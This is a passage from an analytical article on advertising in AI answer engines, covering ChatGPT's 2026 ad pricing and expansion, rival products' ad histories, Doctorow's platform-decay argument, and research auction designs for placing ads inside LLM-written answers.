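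OpenAI has also tested a unit that shows several advertisers at once, again with a second-price auction, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. With B and A in the same unit, B would pay $2.00 a click to stay ahead of A, and A would pay $4.80 to stay ahead of C. If people clicked on each ad as often as when it appeared alone, a thousand impressions would earn $50 from B and $48 from A. If sharing the space halved both click-through rates, the two ads would earn $49 in total, slightly less than the $50 from showing B alone. OpenAI has to test the unit to learn which case is closer to what happens.

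### Prices since launch

OpenAI began selling ads in February 2026 at $60 per thousand impressions (CPM), and advertisers had to commit $200,000, enough for 3.3 million impressions. At a click-through rate of 1%, that would have bought about 33,000 clicks at $6 each. By June, the CPM had fallen to $25 in ten weeks, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*. At the same click-through rate, a click would cost $2.50.

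The fall of almost 60% suggests only that advertisers, once they had a choice, would not pay the price OpenAI first put on its audience. It doesn't measure the value of context, because OpenAI set the $60 price itself, without an auction, for a few large companies that wanted to try something new. OpenAI then let in many more users and advertisers. Mobile Dev Memo had argued in April that the launch price would not survive a large increase in the space for sale, and it thinks future growth has to come from better results for advertisers, not scarcity.

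Many of them objected less to the price than to not knowing what their ads achieved. eMarketer's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost* lists the complaints about the trial: OpenAI reported little beyond impressions, advertisers could not tell whether the ads led to sales, and they had seen nothing to justify the $60. OpenAI cut the minimum to $50,000, then removed it in May. That month it also introduced bidding by the click, announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), and the pixel gave advertisers a first measure of what happened after a click. AdExchanger's *OpenAI says we are clearly in the advertising business now* reported that clicks accounted for most of the spending by late June.

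An executive quoted in Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT* still wanted more scale and the ability to optimize ads for sales or sign-ups instead of clicks. OpenAI added that ability in July.

### What advertisers got for their money

OpenAI has published encouraging results from several advertisers. In August it reported that an online shop had earned three times what it spent on its ads over 28 days. In October it reported that WeightWatchers had paid 15.3% less per customer credited to ChatGPT ads than its average for paid search ads, that the wellness brand Dose had a statistically significant rise in sales, and that 93% of the people who reached Portland Leather through ChatGPT ads were new visitors.

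OpenAI selected these cases from more than 100,000 advertisers, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence of what is usual. Rijo's figures imply that online shops get back only about half of what they spend on ads. Even the threefold return only just covers the cost of the ads for many businesses. If a shop keeps a third of the price after paying for its goods, $3 of sales leaves $1, which is what the ad cost.

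WeightWatchers' figure counts customers whom tracking software credited to the ad, and some of them might have joined anyway, so it may overstate the ad's effect. eBay's ads on searches for its own name looked excellent by this measure, but when eBay turned them off, it kept nearly all the clicks.

The Dose result is better evidence because it estimates sales that would not have happened without the ads, and two thirds of those purchases came from new customers. The size and cost of the rise would be more useful than its statistical significance, since a rise can be real and still too small to pay for the ads. OpenAI is now exploring regional experiments with several measurement firms. Such experiments typically run ads in some areas but not others and compare sales, roughly as eBay did.

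The high share of new visitors is encouraging for the same reason. Ads helped eBay most when they reached people who rarely used the site. If people describe a problem to ChatGPT before they have a brand in mind, its ads should work better on people new to a brand than ads on searches for that brand's name. But new visitors may not buy anything, and Portland Leather's 93% would be the same even if most of them left immediately.

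OpenAI also has some evidence that its matching is improving. According to the marketing agency Noble Studios, OpenAI's head of advertising, David Dugan, said at an advertising festival in Cannes in June that the share of people who dismiss an ad by clicking the X had halved since launch. Better matching would explain the drop, but so would users no longer noticing the ads enough to close them. A rise in the click-through rate over the same months would be evidence for better matching.

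At the same event, Dugan said about 20% of questions have direct commercial intent, AdExchanger reported. EMARKETER had applied the same figure to weekly users instead of questions, which would mean far fewer questions suit an ad. If Dugan's version is right, ChatGPT has roughly the supply of such questions assumed in the opening section's example. Dugan also described a wider group of questions, such as when to take the family to the Alps, that are not yet requests to buy anything but may lead to one.

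### Filling the unsold space

OpenAI has been looking for outside help to fill its ad auction. In September it agreed to open ChatGPT's ads to advertisers who buy through Amazon (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*). It then signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software connects advertisers with websites that have space to sell. Three people familiar with the deals told The Information that the purpose was to fill unused space (*OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). OpenAI's stated reason was that the partnerships fit the way advertisers already work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026).

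Advertisers set their budgets, place bids and upload ads through the partners' software, but OpenAI's system still decides which ad appears, so these deals add bidders without changing the matching. When few advertisers are bidding, one more can raise the platform's revenue a great deal. If another seller of cold-weather dehumidifiers joined the auction for the freezing cellar, bidding $3.50 with a click-through rate of 2%, its score would be $70. B would still win but would pay $1.75 a click instead of 50 cents, and the platform would earn $70 instead of $20.

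Unsold space is evidence against the claim that conversations are unusually valuable to advertisers, at least for now, because if they were, more advertisers should already be competing for them at a CPM of $25. But some of the space is beside questions that have nothing to do with buying, and an ad system that requires relevance should leave it blank however many bidders there are. To sell that space too, OpenAI will have to rely on people's past chats or on brands that only want to be seen, and lower its standard for what counts as a match.

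## How each product went from no ads to a full advertising business

OpenAI ran ChatGPT without ads for more than three years, then opened it to advertisers in 89 countries in less than nine months. The other answer engines moved at very different speeds:

| Product | Launch | First ads | Time without ads | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (launched as Bing Chat) | 7 February 2023 | By late March 2023 | Seven weeks at most | Ads moved below the reply |
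| AI Overviews | 14 May 2024 | 3 October 2024 | 20 weeks | Desktop computers and 11 more countries in 2025 |
| AI Mode | 20 May 2025, for all US users | Tests announced 21 May 2025 | One day until the announcement | More countries, and ads across several turns, in October 2026 |
| Perplexity | December 2022 | November 2024 | Almost two years | Ads phased out by February 2026 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 9 February 2026 | Three years and ten weeks | 89 countries by October 2026 |
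| Gemini app (launched as Bard) | 21 March 2023 | None by early December 2026 | More than three and a half years | A job listing for someone to bring ads into the app |

Much of the difference comes from whether each company already had advertisers. Microsoft and Google could fill a new AI product with ads from their existing customers, while OpenAI had to hire a sales team and persuade companies to try advertising on its product. The Gemini app is an exception, because it has gone longest without ads even though Google is the largest advertising company in the world.

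### Google's AI answers

Google has shown its usual ads around AI Overviews since it began testing the summaries with volunteers in May 2023, under the name Search Generative Experience. It opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024 and told advertisers a week later that it would test ads inside the summaries. Those ads went live on 3 October, only on phones in the United States. In Google's example, a search for how to get a grass stain out of jeans returns a summary that explains the method and includes a labelled ad for stain remover.

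At first advertisers could not buy this space separately or see how their ads performed there. During 2025 Google extended the ads to desktop computers and 11 more countries. The summaries themselves had reached more than 200 countries and territories by May, so most people outside the United States saw them without ads inside.

Google opened AI Mode to all American users on 20 May 2025 and the next day announced tests of ads that could appear below or within its replies. The gap was short partly because Google holds its developer conference and its advertiser event in the same week each May. But it also shows that Google never presented AI Mode to advertisers as closed to them.

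In January 2026 Google began a trial called Direct Offers, which lets a shop show a discount in AI Mode to someone who seems ready to buy. In October it extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and introduced ads across several turns of a conversation. That month it also named AI Mode's lower earnings as one reason for slower growth in search revenue.

### ChatGPT's first ten months of ads

OpenAI began with a narrow test. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans would see ads, and people on the Free plan could opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day. By May, advertisers in the United States could also reach people who were not logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. This significantly loosened the original terms, because OpenAI had promised not to show ads to anyone who gave an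 age under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18. It has much less information for predicting the age of someone who uses ChatGPT without an account.

ChatGPT ads spread slowly at first. Canada, Australia and New Zealand followed the United States in the spring, and the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea followed in August, making nine countries after six months. OpenAI then added 80 more in about two months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 of them, including Germany, France and Italy. India, the Middle East and North Africa came next, followed by six countries in Southeast Asia and Taiwan, which OpenAI announced in September in *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*. The last 26 came on 21 October.

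| Date in 2026 | Countries | Advertisers | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 1 | A small group | Not published |
| 26 March | 1, with 3 more announced | Over 600 | $100 million |
| 31 August | Over 40 | About 20,000 | $1 billion |
| 21 October | 89 | Over 100,000 since launch | Not published |
| Before the holidays | 89 | Not published | $2 billion |
| After 30 November | 89 | Not published | $3 billion |

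The March figures come from a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. The 20,000-advertiser figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. That article gives totals of 63 countries for September and 83 for October, but adding 26 new countries to 63 makes 89.

Annualized revenue per advertiser fell from about $167,000 in March to $50,000 in August and at most about $20,000 before the holidays, because the number of advertisers grew much faster than revenue. The last figure is too low for the advertisers still active, since the 100,000 includes any that tried advertising on ChatGPT once and left. Even so, the business clearly went from a few hundred large brands to many small buyers. OpenAI said in August that small and medium-sized businesses had become a "material share" of it.

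A run rate makes a young business look larger than it is. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), OpenAI's goal was $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026. The $3 billion run rate is a holiday peak, so it doesn't mean OpenAI has met that goal. If the rate rose in a straight line between the published figures and stayed at $3 billion until 31 December, OpenAI would take in about $900 million from ads in 2026, a little over a third of the goal. If growth started slowly and then sped up, the total would be even lower.

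The same article reports that OpenAI aims to reach $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. AdExchanger points out that Meta took 17 years to reach that level. At OpenAI's earlier projection of up to $15 per free user in 2030, it would need nearly seven billion free users, so meeting the goal would require either much more revenue from each person or a good deal of advertising outside the free plan.

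In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) called the August announcement "thirsty" and concluded that OpenAI was hoping to repeat Google's rise even though its situation was different. Google's revenue reached a pace of $1 billion a year in 2003, between two and three years after it launched AdWords, while ChatGPT took less than 200 days.

But Google handled about 100 million searches a day at the end of 2000, a small fraction of ChatGPT's traffic. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume, a run rate of $1 billion is about $1.10 per thousand messages, compared with roughly $40 per thousand searches at Google. The figure for August 2026 was probably lower because ChatGPT had grown, though excluding messages from subscribers who never see ads would raise it. OpenAI's ad business grew quickly mainly because ChatGPT already had an enormous audience when the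 ads began.

### From a card below the answer to a sponsored conversation

In February, an ad on ChatGPT was a labelled card below a finished reply. In OpenAI's example, someone planning a potluck dinner got a list of tips with a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit below it, and a note that ads do not influence the answers. A few companies bought these ads directly from OpenAI.

OpenAI changed how businesses bought ads before it changed the ad card itself. In March it made Criteo, a company with about 17,000 clients, its first advertising technology partner, according to PPC Land. In May it opened a website called Ads Manager, where a business could register, write an ad and set a budget without speaking to anyone. This brought in shops and local firms that could not have met the $200,000 minimum. It also changed how OpenAI had to vet advertisers, because a company can judge a few hundred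 of them individually but has to rely mostly on rules and software to catch dishonest ones among 100,000.

OpenAI also tied advertisers' payments more closely to results, charging by the click from May and letting them bid for sales from July. These changes gave the company a stronger reason to predict what each person will do next.

In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. A person who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the business (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). They can explain what they need, ask follow-up questions and go to the company's website when they are ready. OpenAI keeps the agent's conversation separate from ChatGPT's own answers and from the conversation in which the ad appeared.

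This could be useful to someone with a damp cellar. A manufacturer's agent may know which of its dehumidifiers works in a cellar close to freezing, which saves the person from searching a product page. But it is a sales conversation, and the agent has little reason to mention that a rival's machine is cheaper or that opening a window might be enough. The separation between the advertiser's agent and ChatGPT's own answers is clearest when the person clicks. Ten messages later, they are still typing into ChatGPT and reading fluent machine-written text, and only the label is there to remind them whose interests the agent serves.

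The Next Web (2026) had raised this concern in April, when the advertising software firm Smartly was helping to build such a format. The article described the new ad as a dialogue that imitates the interface people came to ChatGPT for. The tests are small and OpenAI has published no results, so nobody outside the company knows whether users can tell a conversation with an ad from an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

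In October, OpenAI introduced a visual ad format that appears while ChatGPT is making an image, before the answer instead of after it (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). The ads include product pictures and a "Learn more" button. They seemed to be live by 10 November, according to Schwartz's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

Someone waiting for a picture has nothing to read yet, so the ad does not compete with a reply for their attention. The format also lets OpenAI earn something from requests that rarely show an intention to buy, such as a drawing of a dragon for a child's bedroom. But an ad that fills a wait looks much more like the attention economy. In June, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had told advertisers that the company was moving "from the attention economy to the intelligence economy" and wanted to be judged by whether its ads helped people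 get things done.

It also creates an incentive of the kind Brin and Page described in 1998. Faster image generation makes a better product but leaves less time to show an ad. There is no sign that OpenAI has slowed image generation, and it would be foolish to when Google and others make images too. The incentive will matter more if the company extends these ads to other waits, such as the minutes ChatGPT can spend on a long research task.

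OpenAI's ads have spread to the space below ChatGPT's reply, to a separate conversation and to the time before the reply arrives. OpenAI did not put paid text into the reply itself in any of these steps.

### Microsoft, Perplexity and the Gemini app

Microsoft began showing ads in its chatbot within two months of launching it as part of Bing in February 2023. At launch, it told investors that every percentage point of the search advertising market it gained would be worth about $2 billion a year in revenue. Chat was a way to take search users from Google, but it would only pay off if Microsoft could show them ads. On 29 March, after some people had already seen ads in the chat, Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that the company was exploring them and wanted to share the revenue with publishers whose pages had contributed to a reply.

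These early ads were less clearly separate from the answer than ChatGPT's cards. Some appeared when a user moved the cursor over a link in the reply, with the sponsored link listed above the ordinary one. In September 2023 the security company Malwarebytes found that criminals were using these ads to spread malicious software. A person who asked Bing Chat where to download a network-scanning program could be shown an ad that led to a fake website. The criminals had broken into a legitimate business's advertising account, so the ad appeared to Microsoft to come from an existing customer. The ad gained credibility from the answer around it, although the language model had not been tricked into recommending anything.

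Microsoft later moved the ads below the reply and had Copilot write a short sentence connecting each ad to the conversation, much as a separate model now introduces ads on ChatGPT. Microsoft became more careful over time, though people usually expect the opposite. One likely reason is that Copilot's first ad formats worked badly in a chat because they came from search, where sponsored links normally appear next to ordinary ones.

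Perplexity is the only one of the six products to have withdrawn ads after introducing them. It began testing ads in the United States in November 2024 with a few brands, including the job site Indeed and the grocer Whole Foods. Perplexity said it introduced them because subscriptions alone would not bring in enough money to share with publishers. An advertiser could sponsor one of the follow-up questions that Perplexity suggests below an answer, and the question was marked as sponsored. A dehumidifier company, for example, could have sponsored "What size of dehumidifier do I need?" Perplexity's model wrote the answer, and the advertiser could not edit it.

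The trial earned very little. Adweek, a trade magazine, reported that Perplexity took in about $20,000 from ads in the last quarter of 2024, compared with about $34 million in total revenue for the year. Yet in April 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said one reason for building a web browser was to learn more about users and target ads to them better. The company stopped accepting new advertisers that autumn, and in February 2026 the Financial Times reported that it was abandoning ads. Executives said ads could make people doubt everything else in an answer.

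That reason is plausible and may well be sincere, since Perplexity sells itself on accuracy and numbered citations. But the company gave up almost no revenue, as $20,000 a quarter would not pay for one engineer. The decision would have been much harder with a billion users and a sales team bringing in $3 billion a year.

Perplexity has also reportedly blocked advertising that comes through a publisher. TIME has been creating versions of its articles for AI systems to read, including sponsored information that brands pay for, according to *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, a briefing from the IPA, the British trade body for advertising agencies. The briefing says Perplexity blocked this material as potential "cloaking", a search spam tactic in which a site shows one page to machines and another to readers.

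Google could afford to run the Gemini app without ads. In December 2025 Adweek reported that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini in 2026. Dan Taylor, a Google advertising executive, publicly replied that the app had no ads and that there were no current plans to add them. A month later, after OpenAI's announcement, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he was a little surprised that OpenAI had moved so early. The job listing for a director to bring ads into the app appeared later in 2026. The listing doesn't show that anyone lied, because Taylor had spoken only of current plans, but it suggests that such statements may not hold for long.

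Google uses the same family of models for the Gemini app and AI Mode, so someone who asks both about a damp cellar can get similar advice, but with an ad only in AI Mode. Technology explains little of this difference. AI Mode replaces pages on which Google used to sell ads, while the Gemini app competes with ChatGPT for people who have never paid Google for anything, and being ad-free helps it win them.

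### Doctorow's claim about platforms

Technology writer Cory Doctorow, a long-standing critic of large internet companies, gave a well-known account of how services like these change in a January 2023 essay. He wrote that platforms are first "good to their users", then abuse their users to please business customers, and finally abuse the business customers too, to keep all the value for themselves. He calls this process "enshittification" and expanded the essay's argument into a book in 2025.

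His explanation depends on people being unable to leave. A company loses money to attract users, and once their friends or files are on the service, it can treat them worse without losing them. The users then attract advertisers or sellers, who also come to depend on the service. He thinks four things can stop this: competitors, regulators, users' ability to adapt or replace the technology, and staff who refuse to go along.

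Google Search fits Doctorow's account well. Google first showed users longer columns of ads with fainter labels, then used its pricing knobs to charge advertisers more. Doctorow has cited Zitron's reporting on the 2019 emails as an example, and what happened to Gomes, who resisted and was then replaced, is close to what Doctorow means by staff losing the power to object. But the fit is weaker evidence for his account than it seems, because he developed it by studying companies such as Google and Facebook. A better test is a service that had no ads when he wrote it.

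OpenAI ran ChatGPT at a loss for three years, serving hundreds of millions of people, before it sold advertisers access to them. Since February it has extended ads to people who are not logged in and to the time users spend waiting for images.

The claim that OpenAI has begun to abuse users to please advertisers is harder to support. In August it removed the limit on text messages for free accounts, so free users have ads but also get more of the product. The advertisers are not obviously doing well either. Days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). An advertiser who gets poor results at a falling price is buying an immature product, a situation Doctorow's account does not specifically cover.

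There is no evidence that OpenAI is overcharging its advertisers, although its unpublished auction formula would allow this. OpenAI is trying to fill unsold ad space, so it has a strong reason to keep advertisers happy.

Other products do not follow this order at all. Microsoft sold ads in its chatbot before it had many users to exploit, and Google never offered AI Mode as a generous service that it would make money from later. The theory could still fit if these are new features of old services whose generous years ended long ago, which is a reasonable argument for Google. But if any service without ads counts as an early platform and any service with ads counts as a later one, no sequence of events could contradict the theory.

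Perplexity's withdrawal contradicts the sequence but supports the explanation for it, which is that lock-in allows a company to treat people badly. Perplexity's users could switch to ChatGPT or Google in seconds, so it had little power to make them accept something they disliked. If that explanation is right, the risk to ChatGPT's users grows as leaving becomes harder. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations already makes leaving somewhat harder, because a rival starts out knowing nothing about the person. But several rivals are good and free, and OpenAI was worried enough about one of them to postpone its ads in December 2025.

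Ten months is also too short to settle the matter, because Google took more than ten years to go from its first ads to the practices Judge Mehta condemned. Over the next few years, it would support Doctorow's account if OpenAI withdrew the option to refuse ads, put them on the $20 plan, or showed more of them while tightening the limits on free accounts. If the price of a click rose steadily without a matching rise in sales, that would suggest advertisers were losing out too. If free users keep getting more and the ads stay outside the reply, Doctorow will have been right that advertising would arrive but wrong that the service would decline.

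### More ads and worse answers

The dates, countries and formats show that people see more ads in more places than they did a year ago. This doesn't prove that the answers have become worse, though people often treat it as proof. Doctorow's term "enshittification" makes this mistake easier because it covers both crowded screens and dishonest replies.

An ad below a reply takes up space on a phone and distracts someone who wanted only the answer, even if the answer is exactly what it would have been without the ad. The answer may also be better than last year's, because the companies keep replacing their models with stronger ones. Comparing ChatGPT's answers from before and after February 2026 would therefore prove little about the effect of ads. The newer model might give better advice on dehumidifiers overall and still slightly favour companies that advertise, and the improvement would hide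 that bias.

OpenAI's own evidence is about how users react to the ads. In March it reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said few people dismissed the ads. In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong. It has not published the measures. Even if they are sound, they record only whether people feel they can rely on ChatGPT. Brin and Page thought the most dangerous bias was the kind too small for anyone to notice, and such a bias would not change the results of a trust survey.

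## Advertising written into the answer itself

OpenAI sells ads in several places around ChatGPT's replies but not within them. Because people come to read the replies, a company that needs to earn more from each one has an obvious reason to consider putting ads there too.

A written answer has no fixed places for ads, unlike a page of search results, so an ad could go after any sentence. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, give the example of a reply about a family trip to New York, which might move from sights to hotels to transport. Each passage would suit a different advertiser, so one reply could hold several well-matched ads, while ChatGPT shows a single ad unit below its reply.

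A paid mention in the answer could also earn more than an ad box below it. When someone asks which dehumidifier to buy for a damp cellar, the reply names two or three machines, and many people will choose from those. Suppose one reader in a hundred clicks on the box, but one in twenty follows a link in the recommendation. At the $1.72 a click that Rijo's advertiser paid, a thousand answers would earn $17.20 from the box and $86 from the recommendation. The one-in-twenty rate is a guess. The recommendation earns more only because readers take it as advice, so a clear label might remove much of the difference.

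Selling ads within the answer's text requires a new kind of auction. In a search auction, the platform knows roughly how many clicks each position on the page will get before it chooses the winners. When a model writes the text, nobody knows in advance where an ad will appear, how many words it will get or how favourable they will be. Since 2023, researchers, many of them at Google and Alibaba, have proposed auction designs to handle this uncertainty. *LERA* (2026) divides the designs by when the auction happens. An auction held before the writing takes little computing, because the model writes only once. An auction that waits for draft text or word probabilities needs more computing, but it can take the context into account.

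### An auction for every word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then draws one at random. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed an auction that works on these probabilities. Each advertiser supplies a single bid and a language model that writes in its favour, which can simply be a shared model with the advertiser's own prompt. The platform averages the models' probabilities and gives more weight to higher bids:

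probability of a token = sum of (bid × that advertiser's probability) ÷ sum of bids

Suppose two makers of dehumidifiers, Alder and Birch, bid 3 and 1, so their models get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. At some point in the text, Alder's model gives the name "Alder" a probability of 0.8 and Birch's model gives it 0.1. The mixture gives it 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.625. With equal bids it would be 0.45, so a higher bid makes the name more likely, though it can never make it certain.

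The price follows the logic of a second-price auction. If every word other than "Alder" is treated as a single alternative, the platform can draw a number between 0 and 1 and print "Alder" if the number is below 0.625. Alder pays nothing for a draw above 0.625, which produces another word, or for a draw below 0.1, which would have produced its name even if it had bid nothing. For any draw in between, Alder pays the lowest bid that would still have produced its name. For a draw of 0.45 that is 1, because a bid of 1, equal to Birch's, gives a probability of exactly 0.45. Averaged over all draws, Alder pays a little under half a unit for this token, though it bid 3. Birch pays under the same rule when its bid prevents Alder's name from appearing.

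Dütting and colleagues tried the method on a modified version of Google's Bard chatbot, with prompts for an invented airline and an invented resort in Hawaii. When the airline's share of the total bids was between 40% and 75%, the method produced one ad for both businesses. Outside that range, the ad mentioned only the higher bidder. The demonstration used two advertisers at a time and did not measure revenue or what readers thought.

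Several of the sample texts contain offers that nobody had made. One promised a week at the resort for $1,000, another a free fourth night and another 20% off all flights, although the prompts had asked only for a one-sentence ad. When Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel competed, the mixture produced "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel", neither of which existed. Dütting and colleagues expect further training to correct the names. A second way of mixing, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, kept the names right, but under it a higher bid can sometimes move the text further from what the advertiser wants, so the second-price rule no longer works.

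The auction is also slow because the platform has to run every advertiser's model to calculate the payments. Writing the text alone would require running only one model per token, chosen at random with odds that match the bids. With ten advertisers and a 400-token reply, calculating the payments raises the number of steps from 400 to 4,000. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out that advertisers also have to communicate a preference for every token.

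### Buying a share of the words

Dubey, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Auctions with LLM Summaries*, sell length instead. Several ads share a short summary, the auction decides how many words each one gets, and a language model shortens each ad to fit. Advertisers bid for clicks. An ad's score is its bid multiplied by its expected click-through rate, with a discount for lower places in the summary. Its share of the space is

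share of words = score^α ÷ sum of all the ads' score^α

The exponent α depends on how quickly extra words stop bringing in extra clicks. If α is 2, an ad with twice the score of its only rival gets four times as many words, which in a 60-word summary means 48 words to the rival's 12.

In Dubey and colleagues' example, three ads compete for a search about learning golf. Their scores before the discount for position are 0.645, 0.641 and 0.617, and they get 25, 20 and 15 words. With scores of 0.764, 0.710 and 0.113, they get 35, 25 and 0 words. As an advertiser raises its bid, its ad gets longer and attracts more clicks, and for each additional click it pays the lowest bid that would have won it. Advertisers then have no reason to misstate what a click is worth to them, provided the model stays within its word limits and longer ads get more attention.

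Dubey and colleagues tested the design on 1,000 invented queries, each with two to four invented ads and random bids, and measured the total value of the clicks to advertisers. The design did better than showing whole ads until the space ran out or giving every ad the same number of words. Its lead shrank as the summary got longer, since more ads then fitted in full. But the clicks were calculated with a formula much like the one in the theory, in which clicks rise with an ad's length, but by less with each added word. The test therefore shows that a real model can follow the auction's instructions, but not whether people would click as the formula assumes.

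A summary made only of ads is a more flexible ad box, and a platform could label all of it as advertising. But Dubey and colleagues suggest that content providers could bid for prominence in other summaries in the same way. That would bring back GoTo.com's paid ranking in prose, except that readers would no longer see what each site had paid.

### One auction per sentence

*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that puts ads into the answer itself. It looks up ads the way an answer engine looks up web pages to give to the model. For each segment of the answer, which can be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole reply, the system selects an ad and tells the model to include it in that segment.

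Advertisers bid per click. The system multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance to the question and by a random factor, and the ad with the highest result wins. The winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won. An ad's chance of winning equals its share of the total of bid times relevance. In the main test by Hajiaghayi and colleagues, a bookshop bid 3 and had a relevance of 0.87, for a score of 2.61. The four ads' scores totaled 4.83, so the bookshop won 54% of the time. The random factor lets weaker ads appear occasionally, which the researchers defend as a balance between efficiency and fairness to advertisers.

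In one experiment, a model was asked 500 times for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, with three sentences per reply and three ads. Revenue is measured as a fraction of the most the system could have earned. Similarity is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the embedding of each reply with that of a reply without ads.

| Method | Revenue | Similarity to the ad-free reply |
|---|---|---|
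| Separate auction for each sentence | 0.371 | 0.700 |
| Separate auctions that ignore relevance | 0.379 | 0.698 |
| One auction for three ads, which the model places as it likes | 0.238 | 0.715 |
| Ads added unchanged at the end | Not listed | 0.671 |

Hajiaghayi and colleagues conclude that the platform has to choose between revenue and quality. The single auction earned 36% less than separate auctions and raised similarity by only 0.015. The sample replies, from a version with eleven advertisers, differ more than one would expect from such a small gain. With separate auctions, a sentence recommending a novel about racial injustice claimed that customers of a computer chip company tackle the same kinds of social issue every day. With the single auction, the model wrote about books in its first sentence and mentioned the chips only at the end, as what powered an e-reader.

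The similarity score is a weak measure of quality, because a reply that recommended a worse book could score almost the same. The method that left the answer unchanged and put the ads after it scored lowest, even though that arrangement is probably the easiest for a reader to ignore. The trade-off also comes entirely from one type of question.

### A model that learns to follow the bids

In December 2025, researchers at Alibaba's shopping business went further and made the model itself the auction. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, put the user's question, a list of ads and every advertiser's bid into the model's prompt. At first the model has no idea what to do with the bids, and they train it in repeated rounds:

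1. The model writes several answers to each question, and users click on some of the ads in them.
2. A separate program learns from these clicks to predict how likely a user is to click each ad in a given answer.
3. Each answer gets a score, which is the sum of every ad's bid times its predicted chance of a click, less any penalties.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the answers that scored highest, and the next round begins.

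Suppose one answer about the damp cellar recommends Alder, which bids 40 and has a 10% chance of a click, while another recommends Birch, which bids 90 and has a 6% chance. Multiplying each bid by the chance of a click gives scores of 4 and 5.4, so training favours the answer that recommends Birch. If Birch cut its bid to 60, its score would fall to 3.6 and training would favour Alder. The auctions on Google and ChatGPT make the same comparison to choose separate ads, but here it determines which machine the answer recommends.

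An advertiser pays its own bid for each click. Setting a price that rewarded honest bidding would take too much computing, because it would require estimating how every possible answer might have changed at lower bids. Advertisers who want the most profit therefore have a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. How much less depends on how strongly their bid affects the text, which they can't easily observe. Zhao and colleagues prove that honest bidding is best for advertisers who only want as many sales as possible at a set return, but the proof assumes a perfectly trained model.

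The system was tested on 3,000 questions with 100 real ads from an online shopping platform. A second AI model simulated the users and decided what to click. The comparisons included MOSAIC, an earlier design by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, in which a model writes many candidate answers and the auction picks one.

| Method | Ads per answer | Click-through rate | Price per click | Revenue per answer |
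|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with ads and bids in its prompt | 4.42 | 44% | 36 | 70 |
| Auction per segment (Hajiaghayi and colleagues) | 2.98 | 44% | 63 | 82 |
| MOSAIC | 3.33 | 55% | 58 | 107 |
| LLM-Auction | 2.44 | 76% | 92 | 171 |

Revenue was 60% higher than with MOSAIC, although the answers contained fewer ads. The ads were better matched to the questions and came from higher bidders. But the simulated users clicked on three quarters of the ads they saw, whereas real ChatGPT users click on about one in a hundred, so the test can suggest which method earns more but not how much any of them would earn from real people.

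It is also weak evidence about the quality of the answers. Zhao and colleagues say they aim to balance advertiser value and user experience, but in their experiments the user part of the score only penalises too many ads and formatting mistakes. Nothing in the score rewards recommending the right product, though the training method does keep the model close to its original behaviour. The researchers note that a platform could add measures of trust and accuracy, but then some of the 60% might disappear.

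Another of their tests raised one ad's bid from 1 to 100 and left everything else unchanged. The bid had no meaningful effect on clicks before training, but after three rounds of training, higher bids consistently brought more clicks. Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that the auction works, since advertisers need to get more when they pay more. The result also means that two people who asked the same question could get different advice because a company had changed its bid, which OpenAI's promise of answer independence rules out.

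*LERA* argues that designs that depend on training are expensive and less flexible when the ads change often. LLM-Auction did generalise to ads outside its training data, which answers part of the objection. But its prompt listed all 100 ads, and ChatGPT has had 100,000 advertisers, so a real service would first need to shortlist the ads.

### Writing first, inserting afterwards

Xu and colleagues avoid most of these problems by adding ads only after the model has written an ordinary answer. The platform then auctions the gaps between the answer's passages. The ads are ready-made and inserted unchanged, so the platform can check them beforehand and label them.

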